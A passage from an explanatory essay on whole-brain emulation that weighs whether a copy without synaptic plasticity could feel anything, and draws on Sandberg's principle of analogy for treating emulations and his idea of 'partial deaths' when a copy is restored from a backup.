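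People with severe amnesia plainly have feelings, but they can still learn in some ways, so their case does not show whether a brain with no plasticity could feel anything. Timing is a stronger objection to tying consciousness to learning. A pain can begin within a fraction of a second, whereas a single pair of spikes barely changes a synapse. In its first second, a copy with fixed synapses would therefore fire almost exactly as a learning copy would. If only the learning copy felt the pain, the difference would have to come from changes that had so far barely affected what the copy did. Someone who ties consciousness to learning could accept this and say that the process of change itself matters, but they would have to explain why.

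### How to treat the copies

People may have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone resolves these questions. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain. BioEdge quotes him as advising people to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would then be wrong to perform on an emulation of it.

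The principle also applies to a copy that cannot learn, which might be worse off in some ways. A copy of a frightened animal, for example, could never unlearn its fear. A wrong rule could instead cause an emulated person's memories to break down slowly. That person might go through something like dementia, and might be aware of it.

The plasticity rule also affects how much a copy loses when someone switches it off. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which one is destroyed and then restored from a backup without its latest memories. A copy with fixed synapses would lose only its passing thoughts, because it has formed no lasting memories since the scan, while a copy that had been learning for a year would lose that year's memories. A copy with a better rule would therefore lose more when restored, even if restoring it is the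 only way to undo the drift in its older memories.
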